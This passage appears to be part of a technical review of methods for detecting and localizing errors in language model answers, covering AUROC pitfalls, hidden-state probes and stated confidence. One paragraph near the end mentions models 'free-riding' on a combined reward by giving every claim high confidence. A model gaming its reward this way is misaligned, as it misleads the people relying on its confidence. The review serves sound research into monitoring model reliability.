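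AUROC can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed on the first token of an unsupported passage or on all of its tokens. The typical unsupported passage had between six and eight tokens. If a seven-token passage has an AUROC of 0.80 for its first token and 0.52 for each of the others, the AUROC over all seven is their average, 0.56. An evaluator could report either 0.80 or 0.56 for the same detector on the same text. Reporting 0.80 is reasonable if the aim is to find where a mistake begins, but not if the detector is supposed to mark the whole passage.

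### Looking for the least confident words

Qiao's team tested localization directly on the 411 RAGTruth responses that contained unsupported text. For each response, they checked whether the place with the lowest confidence overlapped a passage that people had marked as unsupported.

| Least confident unit | First choice overlaps a marked passage (%) | Any of first three overlaps (%) | Average precision over tokens (%) |
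|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1.0 | 24.5 | 14.0 |
| Word | 4.7 | 26.1 | 15.4 |
| Pair of tokens | 14.8 | 37.7 | 16.2 |
| Pair of words | 14.3 | 35.5 | 17.3 |

The least confident pair of words touched a marked passage only about one time in seven, even though any overlap counted. The method worked well on the sentence "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War". According to the documents, India opposed American involvement. The method picked out "opposed Indian" and ranked the response at the 99.9th percentile for risk, compared with the 39.5th using perplexity.

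Such successes were uncommon, and the table needs a random baseline because some marked passages are whole paragraphs, which a randomly chosen pair of words would often hit. Without the share of tokens that people marked, it is also hard to tell how much better than chance an average precision of 17.3% is. The least likely single token probably did worse than a random choice, perhaps because it usually reflects a choice of wording, like the "Based on" in the response about eggs. Qiao and colleagues treat the localization results only as supporting evidence and don't claim that their method finds the exact boundaries of an error.

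### Raising the score by choosing what to count

Adding easy tokens raises AUROC even when detection on the hard ones doesn't improve. In the six-token Darwin example, AUROC was 0.56. Suppose the evaluator adds 12 correct tokens, such as punctuation and the endings of long words, each with a probability above 0.99. Both wrong tokens have lower probabilities than all 12, which adds 24 correctly ranked pairs. AUROC rises to 28.5/32, or 0.89, although the detector still can't separate the wrong years from the right one.

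Real text contains many such tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that punctuation, digits and mathematical symbols had higher average confidence than ordinary words in all five of their models. This can also make errors harder to detect. In the school budget, the wrong figure of £320 consists mostly of digits, so the model might be more confident in it than in the harmless words around it.

A detector can benefit from the same effect by learning which kinds of words are usually right. In the biographies that Yeh and colleagues studied, about 31% of proper nouns were wrong, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words, and errors were four times as common in the last six words of a sentence as in the first six. The best method they tested ignores function words such as "is" and "to" and adjusts the remaining scores in several other ways. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 and an AUPRC of 0.40,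 but it often flagged correct names, including the film title "A Bronx Tale". Some of its advantage therefore probably comes from a surface difficulty cue, which is where mistakes tend to occur in any biography.

Within-answer AUROC doesn't remove this advantage, because every answer contains both names and function words. Removing it requires comparing units of the same kind, such as wrong and right dates in the same answer. This leaves fewer pairs and usually lowers the score, but a detector can no longer raise its score by recognizing that a unit is a date.

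Evaluators can also inflate a result by trying several units and reporting the best one. On RAGTruth, widening Qiao's window from one word to five raised the AUROC for whole responses from 0.37 to 0.62. On four sets of shorter question-answering tasks, the same change lowered it from 0.81 to 0.75 under one way of labelling the answers. Qiao's main experiments all used a two-word window, which avoids choosing the best width separately for each dataset. An evaluator who did choose it separately would need to confirm the result on answers not used to choose the width.

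## Classifiers that read the model's hidden states

Token confidence is a weak guide to mistakes in long answers, but it uses only the model's final probabilities. The hidden states from which the model computes them contain thousands of numbers for each token, and some pattern in those numbers may distinguish true statements from false ones. Researchers look for this pattern by training a classifier called a probe on labelled examples.

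### From a hidden state to an error score

A linear probe has one weight for each number in a hidden state, plus a constant. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and the constant, and uses the logistic function to turn the total into an error score between 0 and 1:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

error score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The *h*s are the numbers in the hidden state, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is the constant. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, and that for "1839" in the Darwin answer they were 2, −1 and 0.5. With weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 1 and a constant of −2, *z* is 1 and the error score is 0.73. If the numbers for "1831" were 0.5, 1 and −1, its error score would be 0.15.

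Training repeatedly adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a total penalty, while the language model's parameters stay fixed. For each labelled token, the penalty is −log(score) if the token is wrong and −log(1 − score) if it is right. A score of 0.73 for 1839 therefore adds 0.31 to the total if 1839 is wrong and 1.31 if it is right. The researchers then test the probe on answers they left out of training.

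As with token confidence, researchers have to combine the scores when a name or date takes up several tokens. A common rule is to use the highest score in the span. If the tokens in "from 1831 to 1839" score 0.05, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.73, the span scores 0.73. The rule works well when only one token in the span is wrong, but it tends to give long spans higher scores because they have more chances to contain a high-scoring token.

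### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information that predicts errors, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick a value from about 50 candidates. When it picked the wrong one, a probe on its last layer still identified the right one 74% of the time, which the paper presents as evidence that the information was "present but not used".

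*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) explains why that conclusion needs care. If there are only two candidates, a probe trained only on errors could reach 100% by learning to name the one the model didn't choose, which is the right answer on every error. Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared a classifier that read the final hidden state with one that read only the model's scores for the candidates. They detected no advantage for the hidden state on the errors of models late in training, so the model's output may have contained just as much information about the right answer.

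Researchers can also change the hidden states along the direction a probe has found and see whether the model's answers improve. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that such changes failed to correct medical answers even though a probe could predict the failures. But *ChainSearch* (2026) points out that a direction may work poorly for correcting answers even if the model uses it, so a failed correction doesn't settle whether the model uses the direction either.

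### Names and dates in long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of probes for locating mistakes. The researchers asked five models thousands of questions that call for detailed answers, on subjects such as medicine, court cases and the lives of well-known people. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, numbers and citations in each answer, searched the web for them, and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The team counted items with either of the last two labels as wrong.

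The team checked these labels in two ways. First, a person independently researched 50 of the items and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Second, the team had a model reword passages from Wikipedia and insert 904 errors, then ran the labelling again on those passages. Claude caught 729 of the errors (81%) and wrongly rejected 16% of the unaltered details it examined. It missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out for checking, so in a real test such errors would be absent from the score.

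The main probes were linear classifiers trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from all five models. Other versions added adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change how the model processes text before the probe reads it. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy is a slower method that generates ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are.

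| Test set | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did much better than entropy on the long answers. Their training data included no answers from HealthBench or MATH. The MATH result is for whole solutions, so it doesn't show whether the probes can tell which step is wrong. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct details in LongFact, the linear probe caught 65% of the wrong ones and the probe with adapters caught 72%. If a fifth of the details were wrong, the second probe would flag about 14 wrong details and 8 correct ones in every 100.

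For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, entropy scored 0.94 on TriviaQA, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92, but only 0.74 on LongFact. This is partly because a short answer gives the model little choice of wording. The TriviaQA test was also easier, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five or not at all, which removed the borderline questions that any method would struggle with. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did, so success on trivia is weak evidence that a method can locate mistakes within a longer answer.

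The LongFact test is in some ways more demanding than a test over all tokens. It compares names and dates only with other names and dates, so a probe gains nothing from recognizing that punctuation is never wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, scores were broadly similar for people, dates, organizations and other types, which suggests that the probe wasn't just learning which types are often wrong. But the team scored details from all answers together, so a probe could still gain by recognizing answers on difficult subjects. The test also doesn't penalize false alarms on ordinary words outside the labelled details.

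Errors in the labels may explain some of the probe's success. If 200 of 1,000 details were wrong, then at the rates in the Wikipedia check, Claude would reject those 200 along with 126 of the 800 correct ones. If the probe scored these 126 no higher than other correct details, even a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of only 0.81. For this maximum to reach 0.90, about 40% of the details would have to be wrong. If fewer were wrong, the probe must have given higher scores to some of the correct details that Claude rejected. One plausible reason is that both the probe and Claude react to obscure facts, which are hard to confirm online.

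Obeso and colleagues also showed each Llama model a sentence from its own answer and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and further training on the same kind of labels helped only slightly. This fits the distinction between errors that someone can predict from a model's internals and errors that the model can report, although a different prompt or training method might narrow the gap.

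In another experiment, the team stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token's error score passed 0.5 and had it decline to answer. On a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 55% of all questions to 9%, but right answers also fell by about half, from 21% to 10%. The probe is good enough to be useful, despite the loss of correct answers.

### Reading another model's text

If a probe relies on information private to the model that wrote the answer, it should do much worse on another model's answers. To test this, Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters for each of five models, using only that model's own answers. They then ran each model and its probe on the other four models' answers. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the model's own answers.

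When Llama reads an answer by Qwen, its hidden states depend on the visible text and on what Llama has learned, so they contain no record of how uncertain Qwen was about a date. Llama's probe can therefore detect only what an outside reader with suitable knowledge could also detect in that answer. Since the probe does almost as well on Qwen's answers as on Llama's own, most of its success probably comes from signals that aren't specific to the author. A result for Mistral Small 24B also supports this, since its probe did about equally well whether its training answers came from Mistral or from Llama 3.1 8B.

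The small remaining difference is hard to interpret. Larger models were better at detecting every model's mistakes, and all the probes did better on text from smaller models. A stronger reader could therefore hide a model's advantage on its own text, or a difference in the difficulty of the texts could look like an advantage. The adapters may also have taught each model to check facts in general, whether or not it could draw on private information before.

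Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared two models more directly by having both read the same text. They trained classifiers to find the first token of each unsupported passage in answers by Mistral 7B, using hidden states from either Mistral itself or the much smaller SmolLM2 1.7B. The best classifier had an AUPRC of 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral's, where chance is 0.005. A simpler classifier that judged each token separately did better with Mistral's states (0.172) than with SmolLM2's (0.130). With one training run and only 57 of these first tokens in the test set, neither model's states are clearly better for this task.

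Gupta and Buscaldi also tested SmolLM2 on its own answers, in which 2.4% of tokens began an unsupported passage. The simpler classifier had an AUROC of 0.90, but it missed 61% of these tokens, and only 32% of its flags were correct.

### Errors in addition

Facts are difficult to study because nobody can list everything a model has read about, say, Darwin. Arithmetic is easier because the right answer follows from the question. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 652 + 185 and read the model's hidden state at the equals sign, before it had written any of the answer.

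One probe was trained to predict the first digit that the model was about to write, and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. Probes that treated the digits as positions around a circle, like the numbers on a clock, were right about 90% of the time in the last few layers for both the model's digit and the correct one, while a probe that treated them as points on a straight line failed. When the two predictions differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake. This method and several similar ones were over 90% accurate at predicting whether the first digit would be right, on a set where guessing would give 50%.

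The team then applied these probes, without retraining, to grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. They used problems that need only addition and had the model write each step as an equation. The probes were still about 85% accurate. Since they had seen only bare sums in training, they can't have relied on the topic or wording of the word problems. But they could have relied on how hard a sum is, for example whether it involves carrying, which anyone can see from the two numbers.

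These probes flag individual steps, but only for arithmetic errors. In the school budget, they would presumably not flag step 5, because 336 + 320 = 656 is correct addition even though one of the figures is wrong. Their flags therefore match origin labels rather than affected-unit labels. About half the sums in the test set were wrong, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms if mistakes were rarer.

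Flagging a wrong step rarely led the model to correct it, even though the correct digit could often be read from the hidden states. On 685 steps from the word problems, the best detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. After each flag, the team told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it redo the sum. With the most effective wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right ones unchanged.

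### Falsehoods that resemble recalled facts

A probe may also detect whether the model is recalling something it learned rather than whether the statement is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago". This association can lead it to say correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. When asked where an unknown person was born, the model has no such association and names a plausible city.

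To separate the two kinds of falsehood, the team had models complete 12,293 short factual sentences, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model wrote its answer. If this changed the model's probabilities more for a false answer than for the average correct answer, they classed the falsehood as associated with the subject. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated falsehoods and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of falsehood from correct answers.

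| Signal from Llama 3 8B | AUROC, associated falsehoods | AUROC, unassociated falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes detected unassociated falsehoods very well, but page views alone detected them nearly as well without access to the model. Most of these falsehoods concerned obscure subjects. The probes did much worse on associated falsehoods, whose hidden states largely overlapped with those of correct answers. "Darwin wrote The Malay Archipelago" could be an associated falsehood, since Darwin and Wallace often appear together.

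Some of the overlap follows from how the team sorted the falsehoods, because they chose associated ones that depend on the subject's name as correct answers do. The result still shows that a probe can score well overall while missing most of the errors in one group. The AUROC of 0.69 is well above the 0.48 for page views, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors that a subject's popularity doesn't provide, and this could include some knowledge of truth. Cheang and colleagues tested only short completions, so it remains to be shown whether the same split occurs within long answers.

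### Shortcuts through the topic

A probe can raise its score by recognizing the type of question. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a case of this in the RAGTruth dataset. Llama 2 7B made unsupported claims in 86% of its responses when describing structured data, but in about half of its other responses. A rule that labelled every data description as wrong and everything else as right had an AUROC of 0.71. A well-known probe scored 0.70, and a more elaborate detector scored up to 0.75. Within each task, the elaborate detector scored between 0.40 and 0.64.

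This shortcut is easy to take because a linear probe could tell from the hidden states, with perfect accuracy, whether the input was structured data. The team's own linear probe still scored AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task, but fell to 0.51 when they trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on another set of questions. Evaluators can control for the shortcut by scoring a rule that uses only the topic, reporting each task separately and testing on a new dataset. They can also control for simpler cues. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, reports that a probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 after the effect of prompt length was removed, while length alone scored 0.66.

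The wording of the test answers can provide another shortcut. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with false ones written by ChatGPT. A score that compared only the wording of the answers reached 0.98, so a probe could do well by recognizing a style of writing. Their own probe scored 0.96 on the supplied answers but 0.62 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote its own answers. A test of self-knowledge should therefore use the model's own mistakes and include a text-only baseline.

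### Overlap between training and test data

If the same question appears in training and testing, a probe may memorize that models get it wrong. Obeso and colleagues kept their long test questions out of every model's training data. For TriviaQA, however, they split the questions into training and test sets separately for each model, then trained the main probes on answers from several models. A question in the test set for Llama 3.1 8B could therefore also be in the training set for Llama 3.3 70B. The two models often find the same questions hard, so some of the high TriviaQA scores may come from memorization.

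Removing repeated questions doesn't always prevent overlap between parts of a dataset. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) notes that no prompt appears in more than one part of the released long-answer data. But the team had generated 20 questions on each of 1,000 topics, and a model can repeat the same false name or date when answering different questions on one topic. A stricter control is to keep each topic, and the people and events in it, in the same part of the data for all models.

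### Classifiers that do the work themselves

A linear probe can do little more than weigh the information already in the hidden state, but a larger classifier can combine pieces of information and compute something the language model never did. For instance, given the two numbers in an addition problem, it might learn to add them, and its success would then show only that the hidden states contain the question.

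Sun and colleagues checked whether their arithmetic probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5 of the model, larger probes could read each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the first digit of the correct sum became readable only at much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to do it as soon as they could read the numbers. This is good but not conclusive evidence that they weren't adding, because the later layers may present the numbers in a form that is easier to add. The team conclude only that the probes refine partial information about the result. A further control would be to train the same classifier on the two numbers alone and see how much of its accuracy remains.

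Higher scores from larger classifiers don't by themselves show that a model knows more than a linear probe suggests. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports that a network with several layers raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 on long answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. However, its results table lists the same values for AUROC and accuracy in every probe row, which suggests an error in one of the columns. Even if the gain is real, it should be measured against a network of the same size given only the text or the model's earliest layer.

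### Adapters that change the model

Adapters create a different problem because they change the model, so the probe no longer reads the one the researchers set out to measure. Obeso and colleagues tracked this change in Llama 3.1 8B with a test of general knowledge (MMLU) and by having GPT-4.1 compare its replies with those of the original model. They also tried adding a training penalty for shifts in the model's next-token probabilities caused by the adapters.

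| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC on LongFact | MMLU score (%) | Wins against the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with linear probe | 0.854 | 70.9 | 50.0 |
| Adapters as in the main results | 0.894 | 67.4 | 34.4 |
| Adapters with a strong penalty on shifts | 0.890 | 71.2 | 52.8 |

The adapters from the main results reduced the model's knowledge and the quality of its replies. The strong penalty removed this damage and kept nearly all of the gain in AUROC, so it suits anyone who wants a working detector. It is less helpful for measuring self-knowledge, because it keeps the model's output close to the original but still lets the hidden states change. The adapters may therefore have taught the model to detect doubtful details when it did not do so before. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.854 was measured on the original model, so the extra 0.04 from the adapters may reflect what the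 model could learn rather than what it already knew.

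## Probabilities the model states for each part of its answer

To measure stated confidence, the evaluator asks the model how likely each part of its answer is to be right. This doesn't require the labelled examples or access to hidden states that a probe needs. The model can also express degrees of doubt, which a flag doesn't allow. In the Darwin answer, a model might give "1831" a probability of 0.95 and "1839" a probability of 0.6.

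### Asking for a probability

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called P(True). The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". This is a token probability, but the token is a verdict on the answer, so having several good ways to word the answer shouldn't lower P(True), although it would lower ordinary token confidence.

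The team tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 0.5 and poorly matched the share of answers that were right. Adding examples brought the probabilities closer to that share but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own attempts at the question also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Each judgment covered a whole answer. The team noted that the models had no explicit way to tell their own text from anyone else's.

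Evaluators can also ask the model directly for a probability, but the result depends on how they ask. On 99 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues compared the confidence a model stated along with its answer to the probability it gave when asked about the finished answer. The confidence stated with the answer had the higher AUROC for DeepSeek Flash (0.956 versus 0.920), while the later probability had the higher AUROC for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.959 versus 0.937). Each model made only eight or nine errors, so these differences could be due to chance. But when the researchers reworded the question, or asked for the probability of being wrong instead, the probabilities for the same answers changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. These changes in wording were enough to move between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

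### Calibration and skill

Stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the units that the model rates at 0.8 are right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the units into buckets by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares each bucket's average confidence with the share of its units that are right:

ECE = Σ (units in bucket / all units) × |share right − average confidence|

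The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right unit and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The score is easy to keep low when nearly everything is right, so evaluators compare it with the score of a model that gives every unit the same confidence, equal to the overall share of right units. If *b* is the base rate of errors, that constant confidence is 1 − *b*, its Brier score is *b*(1 − *b*), and the Brier skill score is:

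skill = 1 − Brier score / (*b*(1 − *b*))

A perfect model has a skill of 1, and a model that does worse than the constant has a negative skill. The table applies these measures to the ten-step school budget, using origin labels, so only step 4 counts as wrong.

| Confidence in the nine right steps | Confidence in step 4 | ECE | Brier score | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.5 |
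| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.089 | 0.096 | −0.07 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.88 | 1 |

The model in the top row has an ECE of zero, but its confidences don't show where the mistake is. The same happens with any set of units when every unit gets a confidence of 1 − *b*. All the units then fall into one bucket, where the average confidence equals the share that is right, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is *b*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)*b*² = *b*(1 − *b*), so the skill is also zero. Every pair of a right and a wrong unit is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. The model in the middle row always ranks the wrong step last, but a reader who took its confidences literally would trust step 4.

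Skill has the same weakness as AUROC when the evaluator pools many answers. In the earlier example of two 100-token answers with 40 and 2 wrong tokens, a model could give every token in the first answer a confidence of 0.6 and every token in the second 0.98. It would have an ECE of zero and a skill of 0.22, even though its confidences would not distinguish wrong tokens from correct ones within either answer.

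### Five measures on the same programs

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) compares several ways of finding the wrong lines in the same programs. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B each attempted 1,775 programming problems from four sets. GPT-4o solved 46% and Qwen 34%.

To label the failures, the researchers had two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, repair each failed program using details of the failing tests and a reference solution if there was one. The researchers kept the smallest repair that passed all the tests. They counted a token as wrong if the repair changed it or inserted something just before it, which gives even a missing line a location. They counted a line as wrong if any of its tokens was wrong.

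The smallest repair was often large. For GPT-4o's programs, the models' repairs changed 39% of the tokens on average. In another 112 cases, the researchers had to use the reference solution as the repair, which changed 65%. They also dropped about 400 failed programs they had no repair for, nearly all from the LiveCodeBench problem set.

They then computed a confidence for each line in five ways:

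- **Token probability:** the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the line.
- **Repeated sampling:** the model writes five more programs, and each token's confidence is the share of them that keep it. A line gets the average of its tokens.
- **Stated confidence:** the model sees its program in a new prompt, reasons about possible problems and lists a probability for each line.
- **Small probe:** a probe on a Qwen coding model with 0.5 billion parameters as it reads the program.
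- **Large probe:** the same, using Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. This model wrote the Qwen programs but not the GPT-4o ones.

The table shows skill before and after rescaling. Rescaling uses labelled examples to fit two numbers that stretch and shift all the confidences, which corrects general overconfidence without changing their order.

| Method | GPT-4o: AUROC | Skill | Skill, rescaled | Qwen: AUROC | Skill | Skill, rescaled |
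|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.55 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.71 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| Small probe | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Large probe | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence ranked lines nearly as well as the probes did, even though the probes were trained on labelled programs and GPT-4o was given none. But its raw numbers were worse than giving every line the same probability, so using them as probabilities would require rescaling them with some labelled programs.

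Choosing by calibration error alone would have led to the wrong method. After rescaling, token probability had an ECE of 0.01 on GPT-4o's lines, compared with 0.11 for stated confidence. Token probability had the lower error because rescaling had moved nearly every line to about the same confidence, as in the top row of the budget table. Gros and Devanbu call this "bucket collapse".

The probes' results provide little evidence about self-knowledge. On GPT-4o's programs, neither probe had access to GPT-4o's hidden states. On Qwen's programs, a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote them had an AUROC of 0.83, but a probe on those of a model one fourteenth its size had 0.82. Nearly all of what the larger model's probe detected could therefore be detected using a much weaker model that read the same code.

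Detecting which programs failed may also account for much of these scores. About 60% of GPT-4o's programs in the test had no wrong lines, and the researchers pooled lines from all the programs. Judging from the average sizes of the programs and repairs, a detector that gave every token in a failed program the same high score, and every other token the same low score, would have an AUROC of roughly 0.75 on GPT-4o's tokens. The best probe's was 0.76. No real detector identifies failed programs perfectly, so the probes may well locate some errors, but an AUROC computed within each failed program would be much better evidence of that.

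### Unfamiliar problems

Gros and Devanbu trained the probes in that comparison on programs from the same four problem sets as the test programs. They also trained probes on three sets and tested them on the fourth. The next table gives the AUROCs for lines in each set. RepoCod is the most realistic set because its problems come from popular projects on GitHub.

| Problem set | GPT-4o: sampling | Stated confidence | Small probe | Qwen: sampling | Stated confidence | Probe on its own states |
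|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MBPP+ | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| RepoCod | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probes lost their lead on GPT-4o's programs. The small probe's AUROC fell from 0.76 to between 0.55 and 0.67, and stated confidence now beat it on three of the four sets. Part of the fall comes from scoring each set separately, which removes easy comparisons between lines from easy and hard sets. But stated confidence had the same AUROC on LiveCodeBench, by far the largest set, as on the pooled sets, so most of the probe's loss probably comes from the unfamiliar problems.

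Stated confidence did well on short, self-contained problems but poorly on RepoCod, where its rescaled skill for GPT-4o was 0.03, compared with 0.19 for repeated sampling. The 0.94 on HumanEval+ is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on only 24 faulty programs.

Repeated sampling can also miss errors, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In Meyer's trivia test, all three further attempts repeated the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

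### Confidence stated during the work

GPT-4o judged its programs after it had finished them. A model might instead state its confidence after each step, so that it could go back as soon as it became unsure. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested this with four models of 7 to 14.7 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems and wrote two percentages after every step, one for the step and one for whether the whole solution was still on track. Theron kept problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and had Claude Opus 5.5 mark the first wrong step in each attempt. Claude's labels matched a human's on 28 of the 30 attempts checked.

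This gave 2,017 attempts with an error. The models' average confidence in the first wrong step was 95.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, 97.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, 99.3% for Mistral 7B and 99.9% for Phi-4. Llama's on-track percentage fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. In the other three models, such drops occurred at fewer than 2% of errors.

Theron also measured how well the percentages separated steps before the first error from the error itself and the steps after it. Later steps are more likely to follow an error, so a model could score well just by becoming less confident as it went on. Theron therefore compared only steps with the same step number, which gave an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561.

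The models responded to low confidence when someone else supplied it. Writing 10% instead of 95% after the wrong step raised the recovery rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Doing the same after a correct step lowered final-answer accuracy by up to 22.8 points. A low number after a wrong step would therefore be useful, but the models almost never wrote one there.

Model size probably doesn't explain the contrast with the code study, in which Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 0.71. That model saw its finished program in a new prompt and could reason before giving any numbers, while Theron's models rated each step immediately in their own turn. Khullar's finding that GPT-5 judged its patches less well in the conversation where it wrote them also suggests that the setup matters. But the tasks differ, and Theron's comparison is stricter because it removes the effect of a step's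 position.

### Claims in biographies

Stated confidence suits long factual answers because a model can split them into separate claims. DeepSeek Flash gave a confidence for each of the 100 biographical claims that Meyer and colleagues audited. With the corrected labels, 83 claims were supported, 5 were contradicted, and Wikipedia didn't settle the other 12.

Average confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones. AUROC was high, at 0.884, but each of the five errors determines a fifth of it. Over the 88 claims with a clear label, the model's average confidence was 0.91 and 94% were right, so it was slightly underconfident overall. Even with average confidence this close to accuracy, someone who checked only claims rated below 0.8 would probably have missed several of the five false ones, one of which was rated at least 0.9.

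In a larger test, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to break its long answers into claims and give a confidence for each. Training raised its AUROC for individual claims from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact, but on biographies the AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. The gain was largest on FactBench, where the model had barely done better than chance before training.

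After training, the share of correct claims in the model's biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but its stated confidence became a worse guide to which claims were wrong. The Brier score worsened from 0.239 to 0.268. Giving every claim the same well-chosen confidence would have scored about 0.248 before training and 0.225 after it, so the skill of the stated confidences relative to this baseline fell from about 0.04 to −0.19.

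Liu and Wang trained accuracy and calibration separately because they expected problems from rewarding them together. As a model makes fewer mistakes, the easiest way for it to earn a combined reward is to give every claim a high confidence, much like the "free-riding" that Pan's team saw with verdicts. To train confidence, Liu and Wang showed the model pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences, and rewarded the answer whose confidences better matched the accuracy of its claims. When they later trained the model to make more accurate claims, they excluded the confidence figures from the reward.

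### Confidence that depends on the model

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them which was written by a 17-year-old, which by a 28-year-old and which by a 45-year-old. The models gave a separate confidence for each match, so the test shows whether they could tell which of their matches were wrong.

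| Model | Average confidence (%) | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | +0.02 |

Claude Fable 5 was the only model that was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. Three models were significantly more confident when they were wrong. Average confidence differed much more between models than between one model's right and wrong matches. Lee concludes that stated confidence is better at indicating which model gave it than whether the match was right. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed close to 88% throughout, so it could show little doubt about particular matches.

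The negative correlations may not apply to other tasks. Lee used only three texts and chose them to be misleading, with the youngest author writing the most formal answer. A model that relies on formality will be confident and wrong on such texts, but formality might be a useful cue in ordinary writing. The three matches in a reply also depend on one another, which makes the significance tests less reliable.

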